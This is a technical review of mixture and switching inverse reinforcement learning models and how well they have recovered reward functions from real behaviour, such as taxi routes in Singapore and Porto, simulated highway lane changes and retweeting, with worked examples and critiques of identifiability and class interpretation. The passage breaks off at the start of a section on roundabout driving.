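# What mixture and switching reward models have recovered from real human and animal behaviour

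## What the models assume and what would count as recovering a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring, from a record of an agent's behaviour, a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the rewards and an algorithm looks for behaviour that earns a lot of them. Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem in control theory in 1964, and Stuart Russell brought it into machine learning in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi's *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Russell already had models of human and animal behaviour in mind as a possible use.

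Most IRL methods fit one reward function to a whole data set. This is hard to defend when the data come from many people, or from one animal over a long night. A mixture model allows several reward functions and assigns each whole trajectory, or each individual, to one of them. A switching model lets the active reward function change partway through a trajectory. Researchers call these reward functions intentions, intents, modes or goals; this report uses "reward class" for all of them. The analyst usually chooses the number of classes, K.

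### From rewards to behaviour

Nearly all of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a taxi driver, the states might be road segments and the actions the possible turns. The reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that expresses how much the agent wants to take action $a$ in state $s$, rather than a physical reward such as money or a drop of water. It is negative for things the agent avoids.

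The agent tries to collect as much total reward as it can, where a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards.

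A flawless agent would always take the action with the highest $Q$. Real drivers and mice do not, and a model without room for mistakes would give probability zero to any record that contains a single slip. Most authors therefore assume a Boltzmann policy, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but never certain:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

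At $\beta=0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it nearly always picks the best action. Behaviour alone does not determine $\beta$ and the size of the rewards separately, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Raw reward values from two papers are therefore not on a common scale. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) fixed $\beta$ at 0.5, while the choice rule in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) is equivalent to $\beta=1$.

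IRL works backwards, from recorded actions to a reward. The analyst usually writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as "this is a highway" or "this is the destination", and looks for the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this by gradient ascent. They start with random weights, compute the policy, calculate how probable the recorded actions are under it, adjust the weights slightly to raise that probability, and repeat.

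Their example is a five-by-five grid with puddles in the middle and one recorded path that goes around them to a goal. The fitted reward is highest at the goal and lower in puddles than on dry ground. But the path is one of many equally short routes, so a walker indifferent to puddles could have taken it by chance. The fit assigns puddles a lower reward because doing so makes the recorded path more probable.

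### The mixture likelihood and a worked example

Suppose there are $N$ trajectories and K reward classes. Class $k$ has its own reward function, hence its own policy $\pi_k$, and accounts for a share $\rho_k$ of the trajectories. The probability of the recorded choices is

$$p(\text{data})=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_k\prod_{t}\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

Because the sum over classes is outside the product over time, one class must account for every choice in trajectory $i$. If the classes are meant to be kinds of driver and a driver contributes several trips, the product runs over all of that driver's trips.

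Take the simplest case, a single choice between a fast road and a short road, with $\beta=1$ and no future to plan for. Drivers in class A prefer the fast road by 2 reward units, so they take it with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Drivers in class B prefer the short road by 1 unit and take the fast one with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27%. Now a driver takes the fast road on three trips out of four. Class A gives that record a probability of $0.88^3\times0.12\approx0.081$, and class B gives it $0.27^3\times0.73\approx0.014$. If the two classes are equally common beforehand, the probability that the driver belongs to class A is

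$$\frac{0.5\times0.081}{0.5\times0.081+0.5\times0.014}\approx0.85$$

This number is the responsibility of class A for the driver.

The 0.85 only compares A with B, and both may be wrong, so it doesn't show that the driver is an A. The mixture gives the record a probability of 0.048, the average of 0.081 and 0.014. A single class of drivers who take the fast road 75% of the time gives it $0.75^3\times0.25\approx0.105$, more than twice as much. (Papers report logarithms of such numbers, here about −3.04 against −2.25, and higher is better.) No mixture can beat its best single class on one driver's record, because the mixture's likelihood is a weighted average of the likelihoods under its classes.

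Multiple classes can improve the fit only when there is more than one driver. If a second driver takes the short road on all four trips, the best single class chooses the fast road three times in eight and gives the two records together a probability of 0.0050. The mixture of A and B, with its original numbers, gives them a probability of 0.0068.

Expectation-maximization (EM) improves on those original numbers by alternating two steps. In the E step it computes responsibilities from the current classes, which are 0.85 for the first driver belonging to A and less than 0.001 for the second. In the M step it uses these fixed responsibilities to re-estimate the classes. Class A's new share is its average responsibility, 0.43. Each class's reward comes from an ordinary IRL fit that weights each driver by the responsibility for that class. Class A now takes the fast road 75% of the time, a preference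 of 1.10 units for that road, and class B takes it 10% of the time, a preference of 2.23 units for the short road. This round raises the likelihood from 0.0068 to 0.0174. EM repeats the two steps until the likelihood stops improving, though it may have reached only a local optimum.

The improvement is somewhat suspect, because class A now does little more than copy the first driver's record, and the mixture has three adjustable parameters while the single class has one. The better studies therefore score their models by held-out log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts behaviour that was not used to fit it.

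To support a mixture over a single class, the data must contain repeated choices by people who are each consistent but differ from one another. If the second driver in the example had taken the fast road on one of four trips, no mixture would have done better than a single class that picks each road half the time, because two drivers from that class could differ this much by chance. If every driver had made only one trip, the mixture of A and B would predict the fast road 57.5% of the time, as would a single class with a mild preference for it, and data from any number of drivers could not distinguish the two models.

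### When the reward can change along the way

In a switching model every time step $t$ has its own hidden class $z_t$. Zhu and colleagues let the classes follow a Markov chain: the trajectory starts in class $i$ with probability $\Pi_i$, and at each step the agent moves from class $i$ to class $j$ with probability $\Lambda_{ij}$. The result is a hidden Markov model whose visible outputs are actions:

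$$p(\text{actions})=\sum_{z_0,\dots,z_n}\Pi_{z_0}\,\pi_{z_0}(a_0\mid s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\Lambda_{z_{t-1}z_t}\,\pi_{z_t}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The sum covers all $K^{n+1}$ possible histories of classes, but a standard recursion called the Baum-Welch algorithm computes it in time proportional to the length of the trajectory. EM then works much as before, except that each time step has its own responsibilities and the M step also re-estimates $\Lambda_{ij}$ as the expected number of switches from $i$ to $j$ divided by the expected time spent in $i$.

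In a switching model, unlike a mixture, the order of trips affects the probability of the record. This example treats the first driver's four trips as one sequence, keeps the original classes A and B, and gives the driver a 0.9 probability of staying in the same class from one trip to the next. If the single short-road trip came last, the switching model gives the record a probability of 0.066, with a 52% chance that the driver had switched to class B by then. If that trip came second, the probability drops to 0.051, because the driver would have to switch twice, to B and back. The mixture gives 0.048 in both cases. A single class at 75% still gives the record a higher probability than either model.

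*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) makes the chance of switching depend on where the agent is and on conditions there, such as a barrier or slow traffic. It also proves that the 2011 mixture is the special case in which the probability of staying in the same class is 1. Another design blends several goal maps, each with a reward value for every location, using weights that drift smoothly over time, so there are no sharp switches.

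Both of these discrete switching models compute each class's policy by solving the MDP as if that class's reward would last forever. They therefore cannot represent an animal that drinks now because it expects to want to explore later, although they might still sort its behaviour into two distinct classes.

### Why different rewards can produce the same behaviour

Even unlimited data would not determine the reward. For example, we can change any reward function for a driver with discount factor $\gamma=0.9$ by adding 9 to every step that ends on a particular bridge and subtracting 10 from every step that starts there. A driver who crosses the bridge gains 9 and then loses 10 one step later, which is a loss of 9 after discounting. The two cancel, so every choice probability stays the same. But a map of the altered reward would show a bright spot at the approach to the bridge, and an analyst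 might well conclude that drivers like bridges.

The general form of this trick is potential shaping, which replaces $R$ with $R+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom is left for an agent with a soft choice rule of the Boltzmann kind. Pick any function $v$ over the states whatever. Then there is exactly one reward function that yields the observed policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its value function:

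$$R(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 reward values. The policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 degrees of freedom, one per state. Behaviour shows which actions the agent prefers, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from reward it expects later.

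Data can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, the textbook example of ambiguity, if the model assumes a Boltzmann policy, because that reward then predicts purely random choice. If the model instead assumes a flawless agent, a zero reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal.

Cao and colleagues show that a reward can be identified, up to an added constant, from behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments, provided the reward stays the same. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies several experts who share a reward but face different conditions. A mixture model is instead fitted to people with different rewards in the same environment, so adding more people does not remove the ambiguity in each reward. Changing the rules partway through an experiment may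 reduce that ambiguity more than collecting many more trajectories under the same rules.

In practice, researchers narrow the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward depends only on location, or on half a dozen features. This rules out most shaped alternatives because they do not fit the assumed form, but the recovered reward is then partly a result of the analyst's choice of form.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless when all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. Someone who wants a robot to copy a driver in the same city can use the wrong reward if it gives the right policy. A neuroscientist who wants to say that a mouse was thirsty,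 or a planner who wants to predict what drivers will do once the bridge has a toll, can tolerate much less ambiguity.

### Stable, interpretable, replicable

A fit always returns K reward functions, whatever the data. Three tests help to decide whether it has recovered anything.

A reward class is stable if it reappears when the analyst refits the same data with a new seed, with other folds (the portions held out in turn), or with slightly different settings, such as one more class or another discount factor. The order of the classes can change between runs, so class 1 in one run may be class 3 in the next. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, use a distance between two tables of responsibilities that is zero when the tables differ at most in the order of the classes. They apply it to simulated data with known classes, but it would work equally well for comparing two fits to real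 data. A good likelihood does not make this check unnecessary, because Snoswell and colleagues found that EM can reach solutions with good likelihood and poor rewards.

Data preparation is one of the settings. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most multiple-intention methods handle only discrete states, when discussing an EM-based study that sorted students into subtypes using 17 discrete features. Researchers using these methods must divide continuous measurements such as speed, position or blood pressure into bins. If a class disappears when the bin boundaries change, it was partly produced by the choice of bins.

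A class is interpretable if its name follows from the fitted reward rather than from what the analyst expected to find. A reasonable check is whether a person who saw only the fitted numbers would choose the same name. The model's features limit the possible names. A driving model whose only features are speed and collisions will describe every driver in those terms, even one who is following a friend's car. Because shaping can change the reward without changing the optimal behaviour, a state with high reward on a map is not necessarily a goal.

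A class is replicable if it also appears in new data, such as data from other drivers, other animals or another hospital. Held-out log-likelihood does not test this when the held-out data come from the same individuals in the same sessions. In any case, it measures prediction, and two quite different sets of classes may predict equally well. A stricter test is to fit a new model to the new data and compare its rewards with those of the original model.

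A class can pass all three and still be wrong if the same mistaken assumption shapes every fit. An external check is most useful in this case. It relies on evidence not used in the fitting, such as an instruction the person received, a change in the rules, or a brain signal.

### Where the methods came from

The three papers that set up the field contain almost no natural behaviour. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced the EM mixture in 2011 and first tried it on a grid with 12 simulated trajectories, 5 from an agent that avoids puddles and 7 from one that ignores them. They set the number of clusters, K, to 5, and EM returned two distinct policies and three copies. They counted this as a success, which it was for sorting trajectories, but someone who didn't know there were two agents could have reported five intentions.

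In their other multiple-intention experiment, a person drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway while acting out four styles chosen by the experimenters. "Safe" avoided both collisions and the verge, "Student" avoided only collisions, "Demolition" hit every car but stayed on the road, and "Nasty" hit every car and had no preference for staying on the road. The team ran EM with K = 6 and scored it by how much reward the resulting policy earned by Student's standards. This measures useful imitation but does not establish whether the six classes matched the four styles.

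*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed the need to fix K in advance. Its model uses a Dirichlet process prior, under which each trajectory either joins an existing class, with a probability that grows with the class's size, or opens a new one. Two of the paper's three data sets were simulated. The third consisted of twelve runs of a Mario game by four players with distinct styles, and the paper does not specify whether the players were people or programs.

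The method found five classes for the four players. It grouped one of the coin collector's runs with the all-round expert's and split the enemy killer's three runs across two classes. The recovered rewards matched the players' names fairly well. For example, the class with most of the coin collector's runs had a reward of 1.00 for coins and −0.81 for killing enemies. The older EM mixture's classes did not match the players, even after 100 restarts.

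Both papers keep the reward fixed within a trajectory. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) had already proposed splitting the observations into smaller groups, each with its own simple reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes* (Surana and Srivastava, 2014) then combined several MDPs with a Markov chain that selects among them, using a "sticky" prior that favours staying with the current MDP.

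Their data were simulated too. *Vision-Based Autonomous Sensor-Tasking in Uncertain Adversarial Environments* (Surana and Tannenbaum, 2015) describes the same project, in which agents walk through a model town and switch between three destinations. The switching model found three clusters of rewards, one per destination. The estimates from a single-reward model fitted to the same tracks never settled, because no one reward explained them. The simulated agents switched between three fixed rewards, so the switching model's assumptions were true by construction. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues applied the switching idea to recorded behaviour, using the GPS traces of 59 taxis in Singapore.

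## Route choices of taxi drivers

A road network is already close to an MDP, because a map shows which turns are possible and where each one leads. GPS traces record large numbers of trips, but not the reasons for each route, which may have included the driver's preferences, the passenger's wishes or a queue at the lights.

### Fifty-nine trips in Singapore

The Comfort taxi company gave Nguyen and colleagues traces from 59 taxis that all drove from the same origin to the same destination. The team matched the traces to a network of 193 road segments, each with seven features. Six features indicate which of six named roads the segment belongs to, and the seventh is its normalized shortest-path distance to the destination. In the model, all drivers share the same two reward classes, and the chance of switching between them can depend on the taxi's speed. The team chose two classes because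 two of the rewards were similar when they fitted three. They ran EM from 20 random starting points and kept the best result.

| Feature | "Direct" class | "Detour" class |
|---|---|---|
| Jalan Bukit Merah | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| Depot Road | 16.3 | 30.5 |
| Lower Delta Road | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Henderson Road | 20.3 | 15.0 |
| Alexandra Road | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Ayer Rajah Expressway | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| Distance from destination | −49.0 | −9.2 |

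Nguyen and colleagues interpret the first class as an intention to drive straight to the destination, because it has a heavy penalty for distance and a large reward for Jalan Bukit Merah, which is on the shortest route. They interpret the second as an intention to detour to Depot Road or Jalan Bukit Merah. This label fits less well, since taking Jalan Bukit Merah is hardly a detour. The classes differ most clearly in the relative rewards of the two roads. At equal distance from the destination, the reward for Jalan Bukit Merah is 19.4 units higher than for Depot Road in the direct class, but 6.8 units lower in the detour class.

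When the team fitted an ordinary mixture to the same trips, both of its classes resembled the direct one. The switching model also had a higher log-likelihood, but the team computed this over all 59 trips, including those used in the fit. The mixture is a special case of the switching model, so the switching model should fit the training data at least as well. Its higher score is therefore weak evidence that drivers change their minds.

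In the fitted model, a driver in the direct class almost never leaves it, whatever the speed, while a driver in the detour class tends to stay there at low speed and leave at high speed. In the one trip that the paper maps in detail, the taxi starts in the detour class on an uphill slip road off the expressway. It switches to the direct class when it turns into Alexandra Road and remains in that class along Depot Road, Henderson Road and Jalan Bukit Merah. The model therefore assigns the detour to the direct class. This makes some sense if the driver decided on Depot Road while still on the slip road and then headed for the destination. But Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low speed to the slope, which comes at the start of the trip, so the detour class could equally be a label for the first few segments of this trip.

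The road-name features further limit the interpretation. A reward of 30.5 for Depot Road reflects some taxis' use of the road, but does not show whether they chose it because of traffic, habit or a passenger's instructions. Researchers also cannot test the same reward in a part of the city that has no Depot Road. One conference reviewer of the paper by Nguyen and colleagues wanted to see a compelling application before expecting such a conventional algorithm to have an impact.

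### Three classes in Porto

The taxi data from Porto, Portugal, are far larger, with over 1.7 million traces that 442 taxis recorded in 2013–14. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) prepared them for a single-reward model in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and their 2021 mixture study used the same preparation.

They matched each trace to the road map with a particle filter, an algorithm that maintains many guesses about where the taxi is and drops those that later GPS points make unlikely. They then discarded trips that had missing data, lasted under two minutes, contained a loop or went more than 15 km from the city, and trips on which the filter failed to converge. This left 19,359 paths, about 1% of the original traces, on a network of 292,604 road segments and 594,933 turns. Some of these exclusions could affect which rewards a model can recover. For example, a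 trip on which the driver circled to run up the fare would contain a loop and be discarded.

For the mixture study, Snoswell and colleagues described each segment with indicators for its road type, number of lanes and region of the city, and multiplied these indicators by the segment's length. This gave 24 features, and each fitted weight is the reward per kilometre for driving on a certain kind of road or in a certain region. They kept only paths of at most 300 segments.

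To keep EM out of poor local optima, the 2021 paper introduces a warm start, which works as follows:

1. Add up the features along each trip, so that the trip becomes a list of kilometres on highways, kilometres in the north and so on (with later segments discounted).
2. Sort these lists into K clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each trip in the cluster with the nearest average. The size of each cluster gives the initial share of its class.
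3. Give each class an initial reward, which is either the cluster's average feature list or the result of an ordinary IRL fit to the cluster's trips.
4. Run EM from there.

A cluster's average features, measured relative to the average over all trips, can serve as starting reward weights for EM because they favour that cluster's trips. Suppose half the trips form a cluster with 8 km of highway and 2 km of side streets each, and the other half form a cluster with 2 km of highway and 4 km of side streets each. The overall average is 5 km and 3 km, so the first cluster differs from it by +3 and −1. Using these differences as reward weights gives trips in the first cluster a score of 3×3 + (−1)×(−1) = 10 relative to the average, and trips in the second a score of −10. The reward therefore makes the first cluster's trips much more probable than the second's. Snoswell and colleagues prove that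 these starting weights are close to a solution of EM if the clusters are well separated.

They also used clustering to choose K. Before fitting any reward, they ran a second clustering method on the trips' feature lists. This method determines the number of clusters itself, and it estimated about three. That is the number of groups of similar journeys, which may differ from the number of rewards. For example, a long highway ride and a short trip across the centre have very different feature lists, even if one driver makes both with the same preferences.

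The team then fitted the mixture eight times for each kind of start, each time training on 1,000 randomly sampled trips and testing on 8,000. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. A lower negative log-likelihood is better.

| Start | Rounds of EM | Training time (minutes) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL fit to each cluster | 1.17 ± 0.60 | 68 ± 34 | 305.55 ± 1.20 |
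| Cluster averages | 4.17 ± 1.10 | 243 ± 64 | 303.99 ± 3.17 |
| Random | 3.33 ± 1.51 | 198 ± 80 | 305.37 ± 3.17 |

The first start saved about two hours of computation, but the likelihoods of the three starts are too close to favour any of them. The starts may still have found different rewards, since solutions with equal likelihoods had different rewards on ElementWorld, the paper's simulated benchmark.

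Snoswell and colleagues report that the rewards were "largely similar regardless of initialisation method, with a few exceptions", and refer readers to the supplement. The supplement plots only the best set of rewards for each method, so it doesn't show how much the rewards varied across the eight folds, and it doesn't identify the exceptions. The similarity is still some evidence that the rewards don't depend on the initial clusters. The warm start from IRL fits stopped after about one round of EM, so its final classes must be close to the original clusters, but random starts had no such clusters and mostly arrived at similar rewards.

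The slow convergence from cluster averages also counts against three distinct kinds of trip. Snoswell and colleagues attribute it to the data substantially violating their assumption of separate clusters. If so, the three classes may be divisions of a continuum, which a fitting method could reproduce reliably even without natural boundaries.

The comparison also lacks a one-class model. The 2020 paper had tested a single reward by measuring how much of each taxi's actual path matched the model's most probable path, and the match was better than with the shortest route. Repeating that test with three classes would have shown whether the extra two improve route prediction.

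### Who prefers faster roads

Snoswell and colleagues write that 85–90% of the taxi drivers share a preference for higher speed limits. Strictly, this is a percentage of trips, because the model treats every trip as separate and doesn't use the taxi's identity. One driver's trips can therefore fall into all three classes. Treating trips separately suits the paper's opening example, in which a passenger asks the driver to minimize either the cost or the time, but there the preference is the passenger's.

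The data could help settle whose preferences the classes describe. The 19,359 usable paths come to about 44 per taxi, so one could check whether trips by the same taxi tend to fall into the same class. If they do not, the classes are unlikely to be kinds of driver. The supplement discusses another method, Σ-GIRL, which keeps track of who produced each trajectory and sorts people into classes. The paper tests it on simulated data but leaves it out of the Porto experiment because it needs too much computation.

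The preference is believable. A kilometre takes 0.6 minutes at 100 km/h and 2 minutes at 30 km/h, so anyone who wants to arrive soon will appear to like high speed limits. It is less clear which feature the preference was inferred from. The 2020 paper used five categories of speed limit, but the 2021 paper doesn't mention speed limits in its list of features. They may still have been among the 24, or the preference may have been inferred from the weights on road types.

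The remaining 10–15% of trips show preferences for the eastern suburbs, for roads other than highways, or for both. A training set of 1,000 trips therefore contains only 100 to 150 from which to estimate the 24 weights of each remaining class. These smaller classes probably vary more from fold to fold than the large one.

### A preference for the northern suburbs

Snoswell and colleagues report that most drivers also favour the north and west of the city, and suggest that a big ring road there may be the reason. If so, which is plausible, the region weight would reflect the ring road rather than a preference for the region itself. The model has one weight for all highways of the same type, so that weight can't capture the difference if the ring road is faster or less congested than other highways. The weight for the north can, because much of the ring road is there.

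A second explanation is that passengers wanted to go north. The Porto model gives a trip $\tau$ the probability

$$p(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{q(\tau)\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'}q(\tau')\,e^{\theta\cdot\phi(\tau')}}$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is the trip's feature list, $\theta$ contains the reward weights, and $q(\tau)$ is the probability that comes from the starting point and the road network alone. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible trip up to the maximum length, wherever it ends. The model therefore compares a ride to a northern suburb with rides to the south and the east, which its passenger never wanted.

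Suppose that all taxis start from one central rank and can make only two trips, 5 km north or 5 km south, each by the only road. If 70% of passengers want to go north, the model can match the data only by setting $5(\theta_N-\theta_S)=\log(0.7/0.3)$. This gives each northern kilometre 0.17 more reward than a southern one, even though the drivers chose neither the destination nor the road.

Transport researchers usually avoid this by fixing the destination. In recursive logit, a route-choice model, the traveller picks one road link after another. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), shows that this model uses the same recursion as maximum-entropy IRL, the type of model used in Porto. But recursive logit adds each trip's destination to the network as an absorbing state, where the trip ends, as described in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice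 Analysis* (2025). The denominator then covers only paths to that destination. In the example with two roads, each passenger's destination leaves one possible path, which has probability 1 under any weights, so the false preference for the north disappears.

The missing destination may also affect the classes. A mixture fitted to whole trips could separate northbound from eastbound passengers, and the difference could be mistaken for two preferences about suburbs. Because people keep travelling to the same places, those classes could reappear with every random seed and in next year's data, so neither stability nor replication would expose the error. A better test would use trips that share a pick-up point and a destination. The paper's first figure shows taxis taking very different routes between one such pair of points. Another test would drop the region features and check whether the same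 trips are still grouped together.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019) used a year of GPS data from 5,000 taxi drivers in Hangzhou, China, to study how they look for their next passenger. The areas with the highest recovered value were places where one would expect demand, such as bus stations and hospitals. Drivers with empty cabs choose where to go, so it is reasonable to interpret a place's value to them as the prospect of a fare, whereas drivers carrying a passenger mostly choose how to reach a set destination.

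### Recent work on route choice

Fixing the destination removes only one possible confound. Tran and colleagues give the example of a traveller who avoids a tolled road. The explanation may be a dislike of paying, a deadline at a school, lack of access to a vehicle, not knowing about the road, a gap in the GPS record or congestion caused by other drivers. A flexible reward model can fit the avoidance under any of these explanations, so it may reproduce today's routes and still mispredict what happens after a new toll or a road closure. Tran and colleagues conclude that evidence from interventions and from transfer to other road networks remains limited.

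An experiment gives researchers more control over these alternatives. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) models travellers who learn about routes from experience, using data from a driving simulator and from stated preferences. Unlike the Porto study, it compares models with one class and with several. Models with several classes fit substantially better, and adding learning improves the fit further. Learning matters for switching models too, because a driver who stops using a road after finding it slow has changed what they expect from the road but still wants the same thing.

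The 2025 model has three classes. Members of one class avoided the reliable route in the simulator, where they experienced the delays themselves. The setting is stylized and the sample modest, so the paper advises against treating the classes as types of traveller in the wider population.

A model can also do without classes. *AMXL-z* (Chow, 2026) estimates separate tastes for each person from repeated choices in mobile phone data, although it studies where people charge electric cars rather than which roads they take. It divides each person's tastes into a population baseline, a part explained by observed characteristics, and a remainder specific to that person. This approach would suit data like Porto's if the trips do lie on a continuum. *AMXL-z* also uses the person's other activities to build a separate set of options for each charging session, so the chosen station is compared only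 with others the person could have reached in the time available.

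## Driving styles on the highway

Highway drivers have few routes to choose from, but they keep choosing a lane, a speed and a distance to the car in front. People often describe these choices as a style, such as "aggressive" or "cautious". A mixture model assumes that many drivers share a few reward functions, one for each style. But drivers may vary along a continuum, as the Porto trips possibly do, in which case the number of classes and the boundaries between them would depend on the analyst.

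### Four classes among ten drivers

Likmeta and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted ten people into four reward classes. The participants drove on a three-lane highway in SUMO, a traffic simulator to which the team had added a 3D view. Each person completed 50 runs of 40 seconds, for about five and a half hours of driving across the group. A built-in controller handled speed and safety distance, so the drivers decided only when to move one lane left or right.

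Many IRL methods have to compute the best policy for every reward they try, which takes a model of how the surrounding traffic would react. The team's method, Σ-GIRL, needs only the recordings. It uses the fact that if someone already drives in the best way for some reward, no small change in their driving can increase that reward. The method works in three steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the driver's actions from the traffic situation. Its parameters $\theta$ now describe the driver's policy.
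2. For each reward feature $j$, estimate from the recordings how its expected discounted total, $\psi_j$, would change if each parameter changed slightly.
3. Find weights $\omega_j$ for which these changes cancel out. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

$$\sum_j \omega_j\,\nabla_\theta\psi_j(\theta)=0$$

Suppose the policy has one parameter, the driver's readiness to move right. A slight increase would save 3 units of penalty for ignoring a free right lane, but add 1 unit of penalty for extra lane changes. If the driver's present policy is the best one, the two effects must balance, so $3\omega_R=\omega_L$. The weights are therefore 0.25 for the free lane and 0.75 for lane changes. This driver passes up an easy saving, and the method infers a strong dislike of changing lanes. (Strictly, the effects also cancel at the worst policy, so the condition is necessary for optimal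 driving but doesn't guarantee it.)

With many parameters and limited data, no weights satisfy the condition exactly. Σ-GIRL picks the weights that come closest, giving less influence to changes that are poorly estimated from the data. EM then sorts drivers, rather than individual runs, into classes.

The reward has three features, all penalties. One applies whenever the driver could move right but has not, one applies to each lane change, and one grows as the car in front gets closer. The third also represents the driver's wish to go fast, because the controller slows the car behind slower traffic.

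| Class | Free right lane | Lane change | Distance in front | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | Alice, Eve, Grace |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | Bob, Carol, Chuck, Dan, Erin |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Craig |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | Judy |

According to these weights, drivers in class 1 keep right and overtake slow vehicles, while those in class 2 rarely use the right lane and maintain a high speed. Craig moves right at the first opportunity. Judy also tends to keep right but changes lanes less often. A lane change incurs a one-time penalty of 30, while ignoring a free right lane incurs a penalty of 1 every tenth of a second. Under Judy's weights, and without discounting, a move to the right is worthwhile only if it avoids at least 12.8 seconds of driving beside a free right lane.

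The evidence that there are four classes is weaker. Adding classes always improves the fit, so Likmeta and colleagues tried more than four and checked the weights of the extra classes. These were close to the weights of existing classes, which they took as a sign that there were now too many. But two of the four classes already contain only one driver each, so a further class can only split the group of three or the group of five.

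Three of the four classes also give lane changes no weight. They differ only in the weight they give the free right lane, which is 0.09, 0.76 or 1.00. Nine of the ten drivers, all except Judy, could therefore lie on a single scale from staying fast to keeping right. Fitting a separate reward to each driver would show whether any of them fall in the middle of that scale.

According to the paper, poor reward design usually leads to extreme weights, with everything on one feature. Craig's class fits that description, and class 2 comes close. But Craig's weights could reflect a real preference, since Craig never moved left in any of the 50 runs, and a driver who cares only about keeping right has no reason to. Data preparation may also have affected the weights, which depend on the trained networks. Most recorded actions were to stay in lane, so the team oversampled lane changes during training,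 which tends to make a network predict more lane changes than the driver made.

Likmeta and colleagues also grouped the drivers without any reward model, by running k-means on each driver's average features. Again they used four clusters, but got different groups:

- Alice, Bob, Dan, Eve and Grace
- Carol and Erin
- Craig and Judy
- Chuck

Of the 13 pairs of drivers who share a reward class, only 5 also share a behavioural cluster. The team prefers the reward classes because they group Chuck with four drivers who have the same objectives but behave differently. However, the evidence for these shared objectives comes from Σ-GIRL itself.

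Two further tests were inconclusive. In the first, a network trained on one driver often failed to predict others in the same class. The paper attributes this to drivers pursuing the same reward in different ways, which is possible, but drivers with different rewards would produce the same failure. In the second, the team trained an artificial driver on each class's reward and compared its score with the human scores. Drivers from outside a class scored poorly on its reward. In class 2, which contains half the drivers, the artificial driver scored worst of all because its training had failed.

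### The same method on Twitter

The team also applied Σ-GIRL to the operation of a dam on Lake Como and to retweeting. For the retweeting study, they chose 14 Twitter accounts and modelled each user's decision whether to retweet a post. They didn't know which posts each user had seen, so they assumed a 1% chance that a user had seen any given post from an account the user followed.

The reward features were the popularity of a retweeted post, the number of recent retweets and the time since the last one. With K = 3, one class contained four accounts and had a weight of 0.78 on popularity. The team looked up these accounts and found that most were commercial, including companies and bots. The fit did not use account type, so this is an external check, although an informal one on only four accounts.

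The names of the other two classes are less convincing because the weights alone would not suggest them. One class has a weight of 0.44 on the time since the last retweet, and Likmeta and colleagues describe its members as ordinary users who want to retweet popular posts often. The other has a weight of 0.65 on the same feature, and they describe its members as people who don't want to retweet too often. Since weights cannot be negative, the feature must affect both groups in the same direction.

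### A cost function for every trajectory

In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) assume a distribution of cost functions (reward functions with the sign reversed) instead of a fixed list. Their data come from roundabouts rather than highways, but are relevant to the same question. They selected 270 recorded trajectories with little interaction between cars from one German and one American roundabout, and used 210 for training and 60 for testing.

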